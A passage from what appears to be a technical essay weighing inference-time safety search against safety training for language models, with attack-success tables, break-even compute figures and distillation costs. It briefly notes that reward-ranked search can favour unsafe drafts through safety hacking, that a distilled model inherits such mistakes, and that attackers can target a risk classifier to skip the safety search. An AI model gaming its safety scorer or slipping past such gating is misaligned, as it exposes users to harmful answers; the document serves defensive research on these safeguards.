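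Saffron-1 scores all possible next tokens in one call. An ordinary scorer takes a prefix plus one candidate token and returns one number. Saffron-1's scorer, a "multifurcation reward model", takes only the prefix and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers trained it to reproduce Llama Guard's scores on 4 million prefixes from a public collection of conversations. Most of its predictions were within one point of the original scores, which ran from −10 to 10.

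The training text contains only one next token for each prefix, so some tokens never appear in it. The search bans these tokens because their scores would be arbitrary. It also considers only tokens that are more likely under the reference model, to keep the text coherent.

Saffron-1 saves further work by sharing cached results between branches. If two 100-token texts have the same first 80 tokens, it processes and stores those 80 only once, for a total of 120 tokens instead of 200.

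The table compares attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts, with every search method limited to about the same arithmetic as best-of-32.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about a third as many operations per prompt as its best rival to reduce attack success to the same level (roughly 60 trillion versus about 190 trillion), but about 40% of attacks still succeeded. The evidence that answers stay useful consists of selected examples.

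On Alpaca, InferenceGuard kept more responses within budget than best-of-500 did, in half the time. This may not contradict the finding about tree search, because InferenceGuard chooses among continuations only once every 32 tokens and so makes far fewer calls to its scorers than a search that branches at every token. It also has the retry with banned tokens, which the searches in the Saffron-1 tests didn't have.

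Other methods reduce the number or length of the drafts. *TreeBoN* (2024) drops low-reward branches before completing them. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports matching best-of-N with a seventh of the calls to the underlying model in one setting, and with 20 to 40% fewer calls in a fixed-prompt setting.

### The break-even number of responses

Training costs a fixed amount once, and search costs extra on every response. If training takes F GPU-hours, a searched response takes S and a plain response takes P, training is cheaper once the number of responses exceeds

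F / (S − P)

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula to determine when collecting examples from a stronger model is worthwhile. Both approaches need a reward model and a cost model, so building those models doesn't affect the comparison.

The value for F comes from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which puts training a constrained policy with 7 billion parameters at 232 to 240 GPU-hours on four A100 GPUs. Ordinary RLHF on models of about that size took a similar 96 to 192 GPU-hours per run in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), or 24 to 48 hours on four H100 GPUs. The next table uses F = 240 and the Alpaca times above, and assumes that each search occupies one GPU.

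| Search that training would replace | Extra time per response | Break-even number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-500 | 143.9 s | 6,000 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 69.9 s | 12,400 |
| Best-of-100 | 27.9 s | 31,000 |
| Best-of-20, at 0.29 s per draft | 4.7 s | 184,000 |

A service with 10,000 requests a day would recover the compute used for training in little more than a day if the alternative were InferenceGuard, and in under three weeks if it were best-of-20.

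Different hardware assumptions could change these numbers by about a factor of two in either direction. The three models need 42 gigabytes of memory and the largest V100 has 32, so the search probably used at least two GPUs, which would halve the break-even number. A newer A100 might run the search twice as fast, which would double the break-even number.

Training compute matters more. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) criticizes Beaver's repeated rounds of red-teaming and training for requiring too much computation. If each of the three rounds took 240 GPU-hours, the break-even point against InferenceGuard would rise to about 37,000 responses, not counting the annotators' extra work.

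Training can also take much less computing. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid reinforcement learning. They first fine-tune a model on helpfulness comparisons, then use it in place of a reward model while they fine-tune a second model on harm comparisons. Almost all of their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model ran on a single GPU. A final stage that adjusts the multiplier took under an hour on four GPUs, and InferenceGuard would use that much extra computing in about 200 responses. The resulting policy scored worse than Beaver-7B-v3 on the *Safe RLHF* project's test prompts under that project's own reward and cost models.

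### When the two aren't equally good

The formula assumes that search and training produce equally good responses. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested this for image generators by measuring how many images from the model before reinforcement learning are needed to match one image from the model after it. About 7.5 images were enough when a perfect judge picked the best one, but even 32 were too few with an automatic judge usable in practice.

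The answer also depended heavily on the prompt. For most prompts, generating a few extra images with the untrained model was enough to match the trained one. But when the prompt specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the untrained model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Bhatnagar calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training save computing overall, compared with best-of-16, after about 134,000 prompts. For position prompts, best-of-16 would use more computing and still give worse results.

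Language models have the same limitation. If the reference model almost never writes a safe answer to some kind of prompt, search needs impractically many drafts to find one, as the sample-count formula shows. Training can make safe answers common. But search can also do better than training. InferenceGuard kept more of Alpaca's responses within budget than *Safe RLHF* training did.

### Cases that favour search

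Search takes less computing than training when there are few requests. A hospital that runs 2,000 queries a year through a specialized model would need more than six years to reach the 12,400 responses in the table.

Frequent changes to the limit also favour search, because the break-even number applies to each trained policy separately. An operator who serves ten customers with ten different limits needs ten policies. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that changes in preferences also require retraining. Calibrating a multiplier takes less compute than training a policy. LARA's 40,000 calibration drafts would take about 3.2 GPU-hours at 0.29 seconds each, and the operator can reuse their scores if the limit changes later.

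The price of search may hardly matter when a harmful answer would be very costly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a rate of $1.20 per GPU-hour for a rented A100, at which InferenceGuard's extra 70 seconds cost about 2.3 cents per response. If a harmful answer does $1,000 of damage, search is worth that price as long as it prevents at least one harmful answer in every 43,000 responses. But if ranking by reward favours unsafe drafts, a larger N could cost more and cause more harm.

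### Searching only when necessary

An operator can avoid most of the extra computation by searching only on prompts that a classifier flags as risky. If it flags 5% of prompts, the average time per response with InferenceGuard on Alpaca falls from 71 seconds to about 4.6, plus the time for the classifier. The break-even number rises twentyfold, to about 250,000.

The classifier then limits how safe the system can be. Suppose it misses 20% of dangerous prompts and the reference model answers half of those harmfully. One dangerous prompt in ten will get a harmful answer, even if the search never fails. Attackers can also target the classifier, since a prompt classified as harmless skips the search.

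Checking the response avoids this problem. The program writes one draft, scores its cost, and searches only if the draft is over budget. On Beaver, where 76% of responses written without search were within budget, this would take about 11 seconds on average instead of 39. On Alpaca, where only 29% were, it would still average about 51. Safety training therefore makes this kind of search much faster. But most users get the first acceptable draft, so the operator loses most of the reward that search added on Beaver.

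The program can also stop a search when continuing is unlikely to help. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) tested repeated revision of answers to reasoning problems and found a success rate of 68.1% after two rounds and 68.8% after four. With a small penalty for computation subtracted, two rounds scored as well as four, and they used 63% as much computation.

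### Training on the results of search

Distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt what search would have selected from many. *BOND* (2024) uses the exact formula for the best-of-N distribution to fine-tune the model to match it. *Faster WIND* (2024) develops a quicker version that repeats the process. Operators then run the search only while creating the training data.

Generating the training data takes most of the computing time in distillation. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 9,000 examples took about 1.5 hours on four GPUs, or 6 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 17 to 19 hours on the same machine. Producing 9,000 responses with InferenceGuard at 71 seconds each would take about 178 GPU-hours. Distillation from scratch would therefore take about 184 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for constrained training.

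An operator who already runs the search can save its outputs and use them as training data. Even if fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took 12 GPU-hours, avoiding the search would save that much GPU time after about 600 further responses. A new service could start with search while it has few users and its limit may still change, then distil once both are stable.

The distilled model also learns the search's mistakes. If safety hacking leads the search to recommend the risky wasp-nest method, the new model will recommend it too. Even if a filter kept every training response under its limit, the new model can still write one above it. Scoring each new response with the cost model restores that check. If the cost model is the same size, this only doubles the arithmetic of a plain response, and the program needs to search again only when a response fails.
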